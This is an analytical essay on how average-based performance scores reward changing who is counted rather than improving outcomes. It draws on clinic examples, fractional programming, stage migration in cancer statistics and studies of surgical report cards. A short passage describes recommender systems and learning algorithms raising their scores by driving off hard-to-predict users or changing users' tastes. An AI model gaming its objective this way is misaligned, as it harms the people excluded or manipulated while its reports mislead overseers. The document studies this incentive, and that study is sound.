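# How objectives averaged over the people served reward changing who is served

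## What it means to average over whoever is served

Governments, insurers and managers often judge a service by an average over the people who use it. They may judge a hospital by the share of surgical patients who survive, a school by its mean test score, and a recommender system (the software that chooses what a website shows each visitor) by the share of its suggestions that people click. Such an average can rise either because the people it covers do better or because it now covers different people. Anyone with influence over who gets in or who stays can therefore raise the average without helping anybody.

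### A clinic with 100 candidates

A hypothetical heart clinic has 100 candidates for an operation. Eighty are low-risk, and their survival rate is 98% with surgery and 95% without it. The other twenty are high-risk, and their survival rate is 80% with surgery and 50% without it.

If the surgeons operate on all 100 candidates, they can expect 78.4 low-risk and 16 high-risk patients to survive, a survival rate of 94.4%. If the clinic turns the high-risk patients away, survival among those operated on rises to 98%. But ten of the twenty patients it refused die, whereas four would have died with surgery, so survival across all 100 candidates falls to 88.4%.

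| Policy | Low-risk survivors (of 80) | High-risk survivors (of 20) | Survival among those operated on | Survival among all 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 78.4 | 16 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Refuse the high-risk group | 78.4 | 10 | 98% | 88.4% |
| Operate on no one | 76 | 10 | none to count | 86% |

Based on the bottom row, operating on everyone saves 8.4 lives compared with doing nothing, and six of those are high-risk patients. A clinic that refuses high-risk patients therefore gives up about 70% of the lives it could save, while its published figure improves by 3.6 points. To get the same improvement through better medicine while still treating everyone, the surgeons would have to prevent 3.6 of the 5.6 deaths that now follow surgery.

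This can happen with real scores. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, a study of published death rates for heart surgeons, point out that deaths among all the patients who would otherwise have had bypass surgery can rise even as the observed death rate from the operation falls. They also note that surgeons may instead have been operating on too many very sick people. If the clinic's high-risk patients survived at 80% with or without surgery, refusing them would cause no extra deaths and spare them an operation, and the clinic's figure would still rise to 98%. The size of that rise depends on the gap between the two groups' survival with surgery, whereas the harm depends on how much surgery would have helped the people refused, which the figure can't show because it leaves out survival without surgery.

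### The terms

An *objective* is a quantity that someone tries to raise or is judged by. The clinic's objective is the survival rate among the patients it operates on. This is an *average objective*, a total of outcomes divided by the number of people counted, which is called the *denominator*. The eCQI Resource Center's *Glossary*, a US government reference for measures of healthcare quality, defines the denominator as the lower part of the fraction used to calculate a rate, proportion or ratio. The clinic's denominator is 100 under one policy and 80 under the other.

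The *served population* is everyone whose outcomes the objective counts at the time of measurement, which is narrower than the everyday sense. A patient the clinic refused to operate on is outside the served population, even if they saw its cardiologist four times. A *population-shaping incentive* is the gain in score from changing who is counted instead of improving outcomes for a fixed group of people, and at the clinic this gain is 3.6 points.

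Denominators like the clinic's are in official use. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, uses a bypass-surgery measure as one of its measures for assessing clinicians in 2026. CMS's *Quality ID #445* defines the measure as the percentage of adult patients who die in hospital or within 30 days of the operation, and gives the denominator as "All patients undergoing isolated CABG", meaning bypass surgery alone. A patient whom every surgeon declines is therefore not counted. The measure does include *risk adjustment*, which compares actual outcomes with those predicted from patients' recorded characteristics, and this should reduce the reward for refusing patients. However, it can only adjust for what is recorded, and Dranove and colleagues observe that the treating doctor usually knows more about a patient than the database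 contains.

An objective averaged over the people served creates an incentive to change who is served only if people differ in their expected outcomes and whoever pursues the score can influence who is counted. A county health department, for example, has little such influence because it cannot decline a resident. Asch and Werner (2010), in *Paying for Performance in Population Health*, treat this second condition as a point in favour of scoring whole districts instead of medical practices, since a jurisdiction is much harder to manipulate than a patient list.

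### Four ways membership changes

The clinic changes who it serves by refusing patients, but there are gentler ways to do this. Asch and Werner consider a common score for family doctors, the percentage of diabetic patients whose glycosylated haemoglobin is below a threshold, usually 7%. This blood measure reflects glucose control over recent months. A doctor who wanted a better percentage could avoid patients who struggle to control their glucose. The doctor could also change who comes in without refusing anyone, by moving the practice to an area with better resources for managing diabetes.

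Removal and departure act on people who are already members. The same doctor could strike difficult patients off the list. Hospital administrators in England remove people for more ordinary reasons. The National Health Service has for years encouraged them to remove patients who no longer need to be on a waiting list, which officials call validation. The BBC's *Hospital treatments failing to meet demand, say experts* reports that hospitals receive payments for the number they take off, which can include patients who have died. It also reports that over one April and May, validation cut the national list by 100,000 when it would otherwise have grown. The length of a list is a count, so any removal lowers it, whether or not the patient was treated. The Nuffield Trust (2025), a health think-tank, concluded that earlier falls in the list did not come entirely from extra appointments.

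Validation still has a legitimate purpose, because it saves hospitals from chasing people who no longer need them. According to NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026), removals missing from the reported figures for completed cases are not new. They made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and have made up 14% since 2021, and the reasons for them resemble those for the reported cases.

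Members also leave by their own decision, often because the service treats them badly. This is usually called *attrition*, and it can improve an average without anyone trying to. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, analyse a prediction system that its owners train only once. Groups of users who get accurate predictions grow and groups who get poor ones shrink, so average accuracy rises even though the model hasn't changed.

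Reclassification changes the label that decides whether people count, without moving the people themselves. Asch and Werner's diabetes doctor could overdiagnose the disease, adding mild cases whose glucose was never a problem to the denominator. Official rules also allow labels to take people out. The eCQI Resource Center distinguishes exclusions from exceptions. An exclusion removes a case before anyone looks at the result, as when a patient with no feet drops out of a measure of foot examinations. An exception removes a case only if it has failed the measure. Exceptions leave room for clinical judgement, but each one deletes a failure, so they can only raise the score. If 60 of 100 patients meet a target and the doctor records exceptions for ten of the other 40, the score rises from 60% to 67% (60 out of 90).

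English family doctors have worked under a rule like this in the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a scheme that pays practices for meeting clinical targets. As *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* explains, practices may "exception report" unsuitable patients, removing them from the count, which can reflect good care or an attempt to earn points by shrinking the eligible population. The evidence on which is more common is fairly reassuring. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, does find that older, poorer and sicker patients are slightly more likely to be excepted, and that excepted patients are more likely to die in the following year. Gaming could produce this pattern, but so could doctors sparing dying patients pointless blood tests. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*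 cites a large study that found little sign of widespread gaming, with patients' characteristics explaining only 2.7% of the variation in exception reporting.

Finally, membership changes when lives begin or end. A patient who dies after surgery stays in the denominator of the clinic's survival rate as a failure, so the death can't raise the rate. But if the clinic's objective were the average quality of life among patients still alive a year later, a frail patient who died within the year would leave the denominator, and the death would raise the average if that patient's quality of life would have been below the mean. Few service providers affect who comes into existence, but families and governments do. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, lists some of the decisions involved, including whether to have another child, whether to pay for condom distribution in poor countries,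 and how much to do about climate change, which may reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

### Falsified outcomes, changed tastes and honest specialisation

Suppose the clinic recorded some of its deaths as survivals. Its figure would rise, and an auditor who compared the records with the death register would catch it. The 98% that comes from refusing patients is true. Every operation took place and every survivor is alive, so an audit of outcomes turns up nothing. (Overdiagnosis sits on the border, since a false diagnosis is a false record, though of who belongs in the count and not of how they fared.)

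A service can also change what its existing members want. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, discuss this alongside changes in membership because a recommender system that predicts clicks can gain from either, but they distinguish the two. A news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which changes the user base. Exposure to a fake story can make the same reader find it more believable, and so presumably more interesting, which changes the reader. The difference matters for any remedy, because an evaluator who follows up all the original users will notice that the moderates have left, but can miss a change in the tastes of readers who stay and keep clicking contentedly.

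Honest specialisation is harder to separate from selection, because the two can look identical from outside. Shouldice Hospital in Canada repairs hernias and almost nothing else, with an unusually high success rate. KC and Terwiesch (2011), in *The Effects of Focus on Performance*, describe practices there that plausibly help any patient, such as local anaesthesia and getting people moving soon after surgery. They also describe a long screening questionnaire and a rule that overweight applicants must lose weight before admission. The success rate alone does not show how much is due to the practices and how much to the screening and admission rules.

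KC and Terwiesch studied this question using records of 500,437 cardiac patients in California. In the raw figures, hospitals that specialised in heart patients had shorter stays than other hospitals (an average of 3.96 days against 5.47) and slightly lower mortality (2.47% against 2.65%), but their patients were also somewhat healthier on arrival. To remove the effect of selection, the researchers used distance from home, since living near a specialised hospital makes a patient more likely to go there but should be unrelated to how ill the patient is. With this method, the advantage of specialised hospitals was no longer statistically significant for either measure. Specialisation within the cardiology department, on a particular set of procedures, was still associated with shorter stays. So part of the benefit was real and came from how departments organised their work, but the hospital-wide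 advantage looks largely like the result of selection.

Even pure selection may do no harm. KC and Terwiesch suggest that society might be well served if some hospitals took the easy cases and others the hard ones, provided that payments to the hospitals with the costly patients rose to match. The invented clinic reports 98% survival whatever happens to the twenty patients it doesn't operate on, but their treatment affects how many of the 100 candidates live. If the clinic sends them to a heart centre where 85% survive surgery, 95.4 of the 100 live, one more than if the clinic had operated on everyone itself. If they go home untreated, 88.4 live.

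### Following a score without bad intent

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* to the extent that a behaviour would increase performance, and treat whether a given learner pursues it as a separate question. The definition of a population-shaping incentive doesn't refer to motive, so by this usage the clinic's incentive is present even if its surgeons would be appalled to act on it.

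Managers can pursue a better score without quite meaning to. A manager who reviews deaths each quarter and asks colleagues to be more careful about which patients they accept may sincerely think of this as patient safety. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, call avoiding high-risk patients the most consistently documented unintended consequence of publishing results, and write that clinicians may attend to measured indicators "consciously or unconsciously".

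Markets can reward a clinic for having healthier patients even when no clinic turns anyone away. Suppose two clinics are equally skilled, but one has a better survival rate because it is in a younger and healthier suburb. Dranove and colleagues note that many US insurers consult published results when deciding which hospitals to include in their networks. If those results do not fully adjust for the difference in patients, the suburban clinic gains business and the other loses it. The suburban clinic's owners have no financial reason to ask why, since, as KC and Terwiesch remark, the result is what matters to a profit-maximiser.

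A learning algorithm has less information than a manager. It tries variations and keeps the ones that score well, so it may keep one that drove off the hardest-to-predict users just as it would keep one that improved predictions. In the case that Saig and Rosenfeld analyse, the model never updates, so it does not even select variations in this way. A rising average is therefore weak evidence that anyone or anything has responded to the incentive.

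### Fixed and variable populations

The clinic's survival rate among all 100 candidates is a *fixed-population* comparison, because the same people appear under both policies. Counting survivors and taking the percentage rank the policies the same way, since the divisor is 100 under both policies. Survival among those operated on is a *variable-population* comparison, because it compares 80 people with 100. The count and the percentage then favor different policies, since operating on everyone produces more survivors of surgery (94.4 against 78.4), while refusing the high-risk group produces a higher survival rate.

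A rule for comparing outcomes among a fixed set of people does not settle how to compare different populations, in a hospital or anywhere else. The same problem arises in moral theory when a choice affects who will ever live. As Greaves explains, someone can believe that more wellbeing is better among a fixed set of people without having decided whether to rank different populations by total wellbeing, average wellbeing, or some compromise.

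## How averages and sums reward opposite changes in membership

A newcomer raises an average if their outcome is above the existing average, and raises a sum if their outcome is above zero. The same person can therefore raise one and lower the other.

### Adding or removing one person

Suppose a service has n members whose outcomes average A, so that their outcomes total nA. If someone with outcome u joins, the total becomes nA + u and the average becomes (nA + u)/(n + 1). Subtracting A from this shows that the average has changed by

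(u − A)/(n + 1),

while the sum has changed by u. If a member with outcome u leaves instead, the new average is (nA − u)/(n − 1), so the average changes by

(A − u)/(n − 1),

and the sum changes by −u. Nobody else's outcome has changed in either case.

For example, nine pupils in a tutoring programme average 70 on a test. A tenth pupil who scores 50 adds 50 points to the total but lowers the average to 68. If the first nine had averaged 40, the same pupil would still have added 50 points to the total, but would have raised the average to 41. So a person's effect on the average, unlike their effect on the total, depends on who else is in the group.

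Each person also affects the average more in a small service, because the total is divided by fewer people. If a surgeon has 20 patients whose chances of survival average 95%, declining one with a 50% chance raises the average by about 2.4 points. A hospital with 1,000 patients and the same average gains less than 0.05 points by declining the same person.

The table shows what happens to each score when someone joins. If someone leaves, every entry reverses.

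| Existing average | Newcomer's outcome | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above the average | Rises | Rises |
| Positive | Between zero and the average | **Falls** | **Rises** |
| Positive | Below zero | Falls | Falls |
| Negative | Above zero | Rises | Rises |
| Negative | Between the average and zero | **Rises** | **Falls** |
| Negative | Below the average | Falls | Falls |

The pupil who scores 50 and joins a group averaging 70 is in the first zone of disagreement. The second zone requires negative outcomes, which occur whenever a score counts harms. If the heart clinic from the earlier example operated only on its twenty high-risk patients, it could expect four deaths, a death rate of 20%. Operating on the eighty low-risk patients as well would cut the death rate to 5.6% but raise the expected number of deaths to 5.6. If each death counts as −1, adding the low-risk patients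 raises the average but lowers the sum.

When several people join a group at once, the change in its average depends on their number as well as their outcomes. Adding m people who average v to a group of n people who average A changes the average by m(v − A)/(n + m). In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a paper on the ethics of population size, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) give an example that starts with ten people who each have a wellbeing of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, whereas adding two people at +1 lowers it to 8.5. The average is higher after the first addition, but the sum is higher after the second (102 against 99).

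Adding people also can't raise an average above the newcomers' own level. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1. Raising everyone to 2 produces an average of 2, which no number of additional people at 1.5 can match. But adding more than about 6.7 billion people at 1.5 produces a higher sum than raising everyone to 2.

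### The highest attainable average as an entry price

The formula for adding one person compares the newcomer with the current average. Someone who can change the whole membership should apply a stricter test, given by a theorem about ratios.

An average is a ratio, and mathematicians call the problem of finding the best attainable ratio *fractional programming*. Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, date its formal development to Charnes and Cooper's 1962 work on ratios of linear functions, which Dinkelbach extended to ratios of nonlinear functions in 1967. Dinkelbach's paper, *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, presents an algorithm based on a theorem that Jagannathan had published the year before, and gives a simpler proof of that theorem.

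Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976), in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems*, state the theorem that if g is always positive, the maximum of f/g equals some number λ* if and only if the maximum of f − λ*·g is zero. For an average, f is the total of the members' outcomes and g is the number of members, so f − λ*·g is the sum of (u − λ*) over all members, where u is a member's outcome. Maximising an average is therefore equivalent to maximising this sum, with λ* set to the highest attainable average.

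The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Let λ* be the highest average among the permitted memberships, each of which contains at least one person.
2. No permitted membership averages more than λ*, so a membership of k people has total outcomes of at most λ* times k.
3. Subtracting λ* once for each person, the sum of (u − λ*) is at most zero for every permitted membership.
4. The sum equals zero exactly when the membership averages λ*. The memberships that maximise the sum are therefore the same ones that maximise the average.

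Each member whose outcome u is below λ* reduces this sum by λ* − u, so including them works against maximising the average, however much the service helps them.

If a service can choose its members freely, λ* is the best individual outcome available, and the service can attain it by serving only that person. Most services have members they can't drop, which makes the problem harder. Suppose the tutoring programme must keep ten pupils who each score 50. It also has thirty applicants: ten would score 80, ten 60 and ten 55.

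Dinkelbach's method starts with an attainable average λ as a guess for λ*. It finds the membership with the largest sum of (u − λ), which here means admitting every applicant who would score above λ. The average of that membership becomes the next guess, and the method stops when the largest sum is zero.

| Round | Guess for λ* | Applicants admitted | Sum of (u − guess) | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
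| 1 | 50 | All thirty | 450 | 61.25 |
| 2 | 61.25 | The ten who would score 80 | 75 | 65 |
| 3 | 65 | The ten who would score 80 | 0 | 65 |

The applicants who would score 60 lose their places in the second round. Any one of them would raise the programme's original average of 50, but would lower the average once the strongest applicants are in. At the final average of 65, each original pupil scores 15 points below average, which offsets the 15-point surplus from each new pupil. If the programme could expel its original pupils, its average would rise to 80. If it were judged by its total score, it would keep the original ten and admit all thirty applicants, for a total of 2,450 instead of 1,300.

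Thirty applicants can form more than a billion different intakes, but the method needed only three rounds. *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems* (Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno, 1992) proves that the method typically needs few rounds when the problem is to choose which items to include and the data are whole numbers. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the product of the number of candidates and the largest figure in the data. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) applies the method to a similar problem in statistics, finding the group of observations of a given size that most influences a result.

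Ratios are harder to optimise when decisions are made over time, because dynamic programming, the standard way to plan a sequence of choices, doesn't work on them directly. In *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) solve this problem for the Sharpe ratio, which measures an investment's return relative to its risk. They use Dinkelbach's approach to replace the ratio with a series of problems that dynamic programming can handle, and suggest that similar methods might work for other ratios. So the difficulty of optimising a ratio does little to stop a service from acting on the incentive to select whom it serves, though most services will find it harder to predict each applicant's outcome.

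The entry threshold also depends on how much of the membership can change. If the tutoring programme had to keep 10,000 pupils scoring 50, rather than ten, it would reach its highest attainable average, about 50.04, by admitting all thirty applicants, including those who would score 55. Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result for moral theories. When a choice leaves a large enough population unaffected, ranking the options by average wellbeing gives the same order as subtracting that population's average from the wellbeing of each person added and summing the results. Philosophers call a theory that subtracts a fixed amount from each life in this way a *critical-level view*. The threshold is therefore close to the current average for small changes to a large group, but it can rise as high as the best individual outcome when whoever is trying to raise the average can replace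 everyone.

### What a sum rewards

Under a summed objective, anyone with a positive outcome raises the total, so a service gains by enrolling even people who need nothing from it. Suppose the heart clinic's objective were the number of its patients alive after 30 days. If it invited 1,000 healthy people for a check-up, perhaps 999 would be alive a month later, adding 999 to its score without the clinic saving anyone. Operating on all twenty high-risk patients would add only 16.

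A sum can also rise when a service takes on more people than it can serve well. If a teacher has 20 pupils who average 80, their scores total 1,600. If the class doubles and the average drops to 45, the total rises to 1,800, even if all the original pupils now do much worse. The average falls in that case, but it would also fall if the original pupils did as well as before and the new ones were weaker.

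Sums are also a problem because they depend on where zero is. Greaves points out that adding up wellbeing makes sense only relative to a zero point, which philosophers usually put at the level where life becomes worth living. In public services, the zero is often an accident of how someone designed the scale. A pupil who scores 40 out of 100 adds 40 to a school's total, but subtracts 10 if the school reports scores as points above or below 50.

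At the clinic, operating on all 100 candidates produces both the most survivors of surgery and the most deaths after it. Managers would therefore accept everyone to maximise the number of surviving patients, but no one to minimise the number of deaths among their patients. Averages avoid this conflict because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to every average, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. The option with the highest survival rate is always the one with the lowest death rate.

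### When the number of places is fixed

If a service must fill exactly k places, the average is always the sum divided by k, so both rank possible intakes in the same order. Both are highest when the places go to the k people with the best expected outcomes. A clinic with 80 places would choose the 80 low-risk patients under either objective. Switching from an average to a sum therefore doesn't help the people a full service turns away.

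The two objectives diverge again if places can stay empty. With 90 places, a clinic that wanted the most survivors would give the last ten to high-risk patients, for 86.4 survivors. This would lower its survival rate from 98% to 96%, so a clinic that wanted the best rate would leave those ten places empty. Requiring the clinic to treat a minimum number of patients would limit this. But if the clinic can rank its candidates accurately, it has no reason to exceed the minimum unless the next patient's chances are at least as good as the average.

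### Levels and gains

In all these examples, the score counts a *level*, meaning how a person fares after using the service. A *gain* is that level minus how the person would have fared without the service. At the clinic, surgery raises a low-risk patient's chance of survival by three percentage points and a high-risk patient's by thirty.

| Who has surgery | Survivors of surgery | Survival rate | Lives saved by surgery | Lives saved per 100 operations |
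|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 candidates | 94.4 | 94.4% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 80 low-risk | 78.4 | 98% | 2.4 | 3 |
| 20 high-risk | 16 | 80% | 6 | 30 |
| 20 high-risk and 60 low-risk | 74.8 | 93.5% | 7.8 | 9.75 |

With 80 places to fill, a clinic that selects on levels picks 80 low-risk patients. If it selects on gains, it picks all 20 high-risk patients and 60 low-risk ones, which saves 5.4 more lives but lowers the clinic's survival rate by 4.5 points. Averaging the levels or gains instead of adding them up doesn't change which patients the clinic picks here.

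When the number of operations can vary, averaging the gains still gives the clinic an incentive to select patients, but in the opposite direction. The average gain is highest, at 30 lives per 100 operations, if the clinic treats only the high-risk group. A clinic judged by this average would turn away the 80 low-risk patients and give up the 2.4 lives that surgery would have saved among them.

Adding up gains removes this problem, at least in principle. Of the 100 candidates, the number who survive under any policy is the 86 who would survive without surgery plus the total gain among those who have it. The 86 is the same whatever the clinic does, so the most candidates survive under the policy with the largest total gain. A healthy person who comes for a check-up adds nothing to the total. If operations are costly, the clinic can subtract the value of the resources each one uses, so that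 it doesn't operate for a negligible benefit.

These objectives differ in what they deduct from each person's outcome before adding the outcomes up. A plain sum deducts nothing. Maximising an average amounts to deducting λ* from everyone's outcome. For a clinic that can choose its patients freely, λ* is 0.98, so a high-risk patient with a 0.80 chance of surviving surgery counts as a loss of 0.18. A sum of gains deducts each person's expected outcome without the service, which is 0.50 for that patient, leaving a gain of 0.30. The drawback is that gains must be estimated, while outcome levels can be taken from records, because nobody can observe how a patient who had surgery would have fared without it.

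### Moving people between groups

Many services report several averages, such as the survival rate at each stage of a cancer. Whoever runs such a service can raise these averages without excluding anyone, by moving people from one group to another. Statisticians call this the *Will Rogers phenomenon*, after a joke attributed to the comedian that when people left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states.

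*A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, by Stander and Stander, illustrates the phenomenon with birds on an island. Three birds in the north have biomasses of 1, 2 and 3, and three in the south have biomasses of 4, 5 and 6. If the bird of biomass 4 flies north, the northern average rises from 2 to 2.5 and the southern average from 5 to 5.5, though no bird has grown.

This follows from the formulas for adding and removing one member. The bird raises the northern average by joining, because its score of 4 is above that group's average of 2, and raises the southern average by leaving, because 4 is below that group's average of 5. Both averages rise whenever the member who moves scores above the average of the group they join and below the average of the group they leave. The island's average stays at 3.5 because the lower-scoring group now contains four of the six birds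 instead of three.

The averages of two groups can both rise even when everyone is worse off. Tarsney and colleagues construct such a case to object to a moral view that adds up the average wellbeing of each generation. One group has two people, with wellbeing of 31 and 21, and the other has one person, at 11. Each person loses a point, and the one who was at 21 moves to the second group. The first group's average rises from 26 to 30 and the second's from 11 to 15.

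The best-known real example comes from lung cancer. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher for the later patients in each of the three main stages, which doctors assign according to the tumour, the lymph nodes and any metastases (cancer that has spread elsewhere in the body). But the later patients had also had many new kinds of scan, which revealed metastases that would previously have gone unnoticed.

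Doctors therefore placed many patients in a worse stage than they would have in the 1950s. These patients had poorer prospects than others in the stage they left, but better prospects than others in the stage they joined. Survival therefore rose in both stages, even though nothing changed for individual patients. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which new scans can't alter, survival was similar in the two periods.

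This *stage migration* doesn't explain everything Feinstein and colleagues found. Survival was also higher among the later patients as a whole, and moving patients between stages can't change the overall rate. The researchers also report a favourable "zero-time shift", a change in when doctors start counting survival. If a scan finds a cancer earlier, the patient's measured survival is longer, even if they die on the same day they otherwise would have.

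A more recent case shows the effect of reclassification alone, because the patients are the same before and after. Stander and Stander discuss 3,147 breast-cancer patients whom Tan and colleagues classified under two successive editions of a staging manual. The newer edition moved 323 patients from stage 2 to stage 3 because their cancer had spread to four or more armpit lymph nodes. Twenty patients moved from stage 3 to stage 4, and another twenty moved the other way.

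| Stage | Patients, old edition | Five-year survival, old edition | Patients, new edition | Five-year survival, new edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 706 | 96.9% | 706 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 1,553 | 82.9% | 1,230 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 531 | 50.6% | 854 | 59.0% |
| 4 | 357 | 14.4% | 357 | 12.6% |

Survival in stage 3 appears to have improved by more than eight percentage points. Weighting each stage by its number of patients gives an overall survival rate of 72.8% under both editions, because nobody's treatment or survival had changed. The figures imply that about 71% of the 323 patients who moved from stage 2 to stage 3 survived for five years, which is between the two stages' original rates. The stage 4 survival rate fell because the twenty patients who left that stage were less severely ill than the twenty who replaced them.

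Stage migration can also affect how regulators judge surgeons. Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, review a US accreditation rule that requires lung-cancer surgeons to have lymph nodes examined from at least four places in the chest. A hospital's cancer programme must comply in at least 80% of eligible operations. A more thorough examination finds cancer in the nodes of some patients who would otherwise count as node-negative. Moving them to the node-positive group raises survival in both groups, so a hospital that examines more nodes will look better at each stage even if none of its patients lives longer.

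The reviewers note that the studies behind an earlier version of the rule compared patients within stages, which leaves them open to this effect. Survival across all patients is a better test, and the evidence on that test is mixed. At one large cancer centre, operations that met the standard moved 21% of patients to a higher stage, compared with 13% for operations that did not, but overall survival was significantly better only among patients who had stage 3 disease before surgery. The reviewers caution that surgeons at such a centre probably examined nodes thoroughly even when they missed the standard, which would hide part of any benefit. They still support the rule as a minimum standard for hospitals, because accurate staging helps doctors decide who needs further treatment.

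Analysts can try to correct stage-by-stage figures for migration. Stander and Stander propose calculating the share of patients in each old stage who moved to each new one, then weighting the new survival rates by those shares. About 79% of the old stage 2 patients stayed in stage 2 and 21% moved to stage 3, so the expected survival of the old stage 2 group is 79% of the new stage 2 rate plus 21% of the new stage 3 rate.

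This method wrongly assigns the people who moved the average survival of the group they joined, although they were healthier than the patients already there. Applied to the breast-cancer table, the correction shows survival falling by 2.4 points for the original stage 2 patients and rising by 6.7 points for the original stage 3 patients, even though neither group's survival changed. Following the individuals is safer. Of the 1,553 patients who began in stage 2, 82.9% survived for five years, whichever edition of the manual their doctors used.

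## Surgical report cards and the avoidance of high-risk patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body around a blockage in a heart artery. Surgeons in these states faced much the same incentive as the hypothetical clinic, while surgeons in most other states did not. Researchers have used this difference, and later ones like it, to study whether doctors turn away high-risk patients to protect a published score.

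### What the two states published

*Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) describes how New York's bypass surgery results became public. On December 5, 1990, *The New York Times* printed the number of bypass patients and the risk-adjusted death rate for every hospital in the state that performed the operation, covering July 1989 through June 1990. The state had not planned to name surgeons, but *Newsday* sued for the data and published surgeons' results in December 1991. From 1992 the state released hospital and surgeon results every year, though it listed only surgeons who had performed at least 200 operations in three years. Hospitals and surgeons whose adjusted rate was more than 150% above the state average faced a review and might have to stop operating temporarily.

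Pennsylvania followed in November 1992 with results for hospitals and surgeons. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues (2010), in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*, explain that the state agency rates anyone who performed at least 30 operations in the year. It calculates the range of death rates expected given the patients' health, then reports whether the actual rate was above, within or below that range.

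Both states therefore used risk adjustment but, like the current federal measure, counted only people who had the operation.

Surgeons had more to lose from a bad rating than to gain from a good one. Wang and colleagues found that Pennsylvania surgeons with a poor rating, or with none, operated on fewer patients between 1998 and 2005. Good ratings brought surgeons no extra patients, and hospitals' patient numbers did not respond to ratings.

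### Counting everyone who had a heart attack

To find out what happened to patients who did not have surgery, Dranove and colleagues studied people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Almost all patients who survive the first moments of a heart attack end up in hospital, so a surgeon worried about a rating can influence who has a bypass but not who is in this group. Bypass surgery is also a common treatment for these patients. In 1994, 16% of elderly heart attack patients had the operation within a year, and they made up about a quarter of all elderly bypass patients.

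The data came from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They covered 1,770,452 heart attack patients and 967,882 bypass patients from 1987 to 1994, with some people in both groups. The researchers measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission. This measure is crude because about 71% of the heart attack patients had not been in hospital that year and so all count as equally healthy.

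The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change elsewhere, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Between 1990 and 1994, the average prior-year cost for bypass patients fell by 7.0% in the two states, from $4,850 to $4,511, and by 1.6% in neighbouring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is a first estimate of how far report cards shifted surgery towards healthier people. Among heart attack patients, prior-year costs rose by about 8.5% in both groups of states, so the shift does not reflect a healthier elderly population in New York and Pennsylvania.

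The full estimates use every state and every year, in an equation of the form

ln(h) = A + B + pL + controls.

Here h is the average severity of a hospital's bypass patients in a given year, A is a constant for its state, and B is a constant for the year. L is 1 if report cards were in force and 0 otherwise, so p gives their effect as an approximate percentage. The controls include the hospital's size, ownership and teaching status. The method works only if nothing else changed the treatment of heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time.

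By this method, the severity of illness among bypass patients fell by between 3.7% and 5.3%, depending on the measure of severity and the date from which the researchers treated report cards as being in effect. Severity among heart attack patients did not fall.

The next table shows the effects of report cards on heart attack patients in the year after admission, assuming the cards took effect in 1991 in New York and 1993 in Pennsylvania. "Sicker" patients, about 29% of the total, had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. In angioplasty, the main alternative to bypass surgery, a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon. Effects are in percentage points, and those in bold are statistically significant.

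| Within a year of the heart attack | Base rate | All patients | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | 13.1% | **+0.60** | **+0.81** | +0.16 |
| Angioplasty | 12.4% | −1.69 | −1.73 | **−1.50** |
| Readmission with heart failure | 9.4% | **+0.50** | **−0.20** | **+2.07** |
| Readmission with another heart attack | 5.5% | +0.02 | −0.15 | **+0.40** |
| Death | 33% | +0.45 | +0.37 | +0.35 |

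Report cards increased the number of bypass operations, and the extra operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients did not have more bypasses, and they had fewer angioplasties and considerably more heart failure. Hospital spending in the year after the heart attack rose by about 4%. The evidence on deaths is weak. Deaths among sicker patients rose by a significant 0.82 points when the researchers treated report cards as effective from 1993 in both states, but did not rise significantly with the dates used in the table.

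The increase in heart failure is puzzlingly large. About 1.5 fewer in every 100 sicker patients had an angioplasty, while about two more returned to hospital with heart failure. Even if every missed angioplasty had caused a readmission, that would not explain the whole increase. The fall in angioplasty is also odd, since the report cards covered only bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment for sick patients, and they did find that heart attack patients waited longer for it. They call the size of the effect plausible, but think that other changes in medical practice, which their data do not show, probably contributed.

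The main results held in several checks. When the researchers used only the three neighbouring states for comparison, bypass surgery became 0.96 points less common among sicker patients and 0.98 points more common among healthier ones. The harm to sicker patients remained, though the rise in spending was no longer significant. The rise in complications also remained after the researchers allowed for existing trends in the two states. But only two states had adopted report cards, so another change in cardiac care specific to those states in the early 1990s could have affected the results. The data also cover at most the first four years, too short a time for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve their skills.

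### Better matching of patients to hospitals

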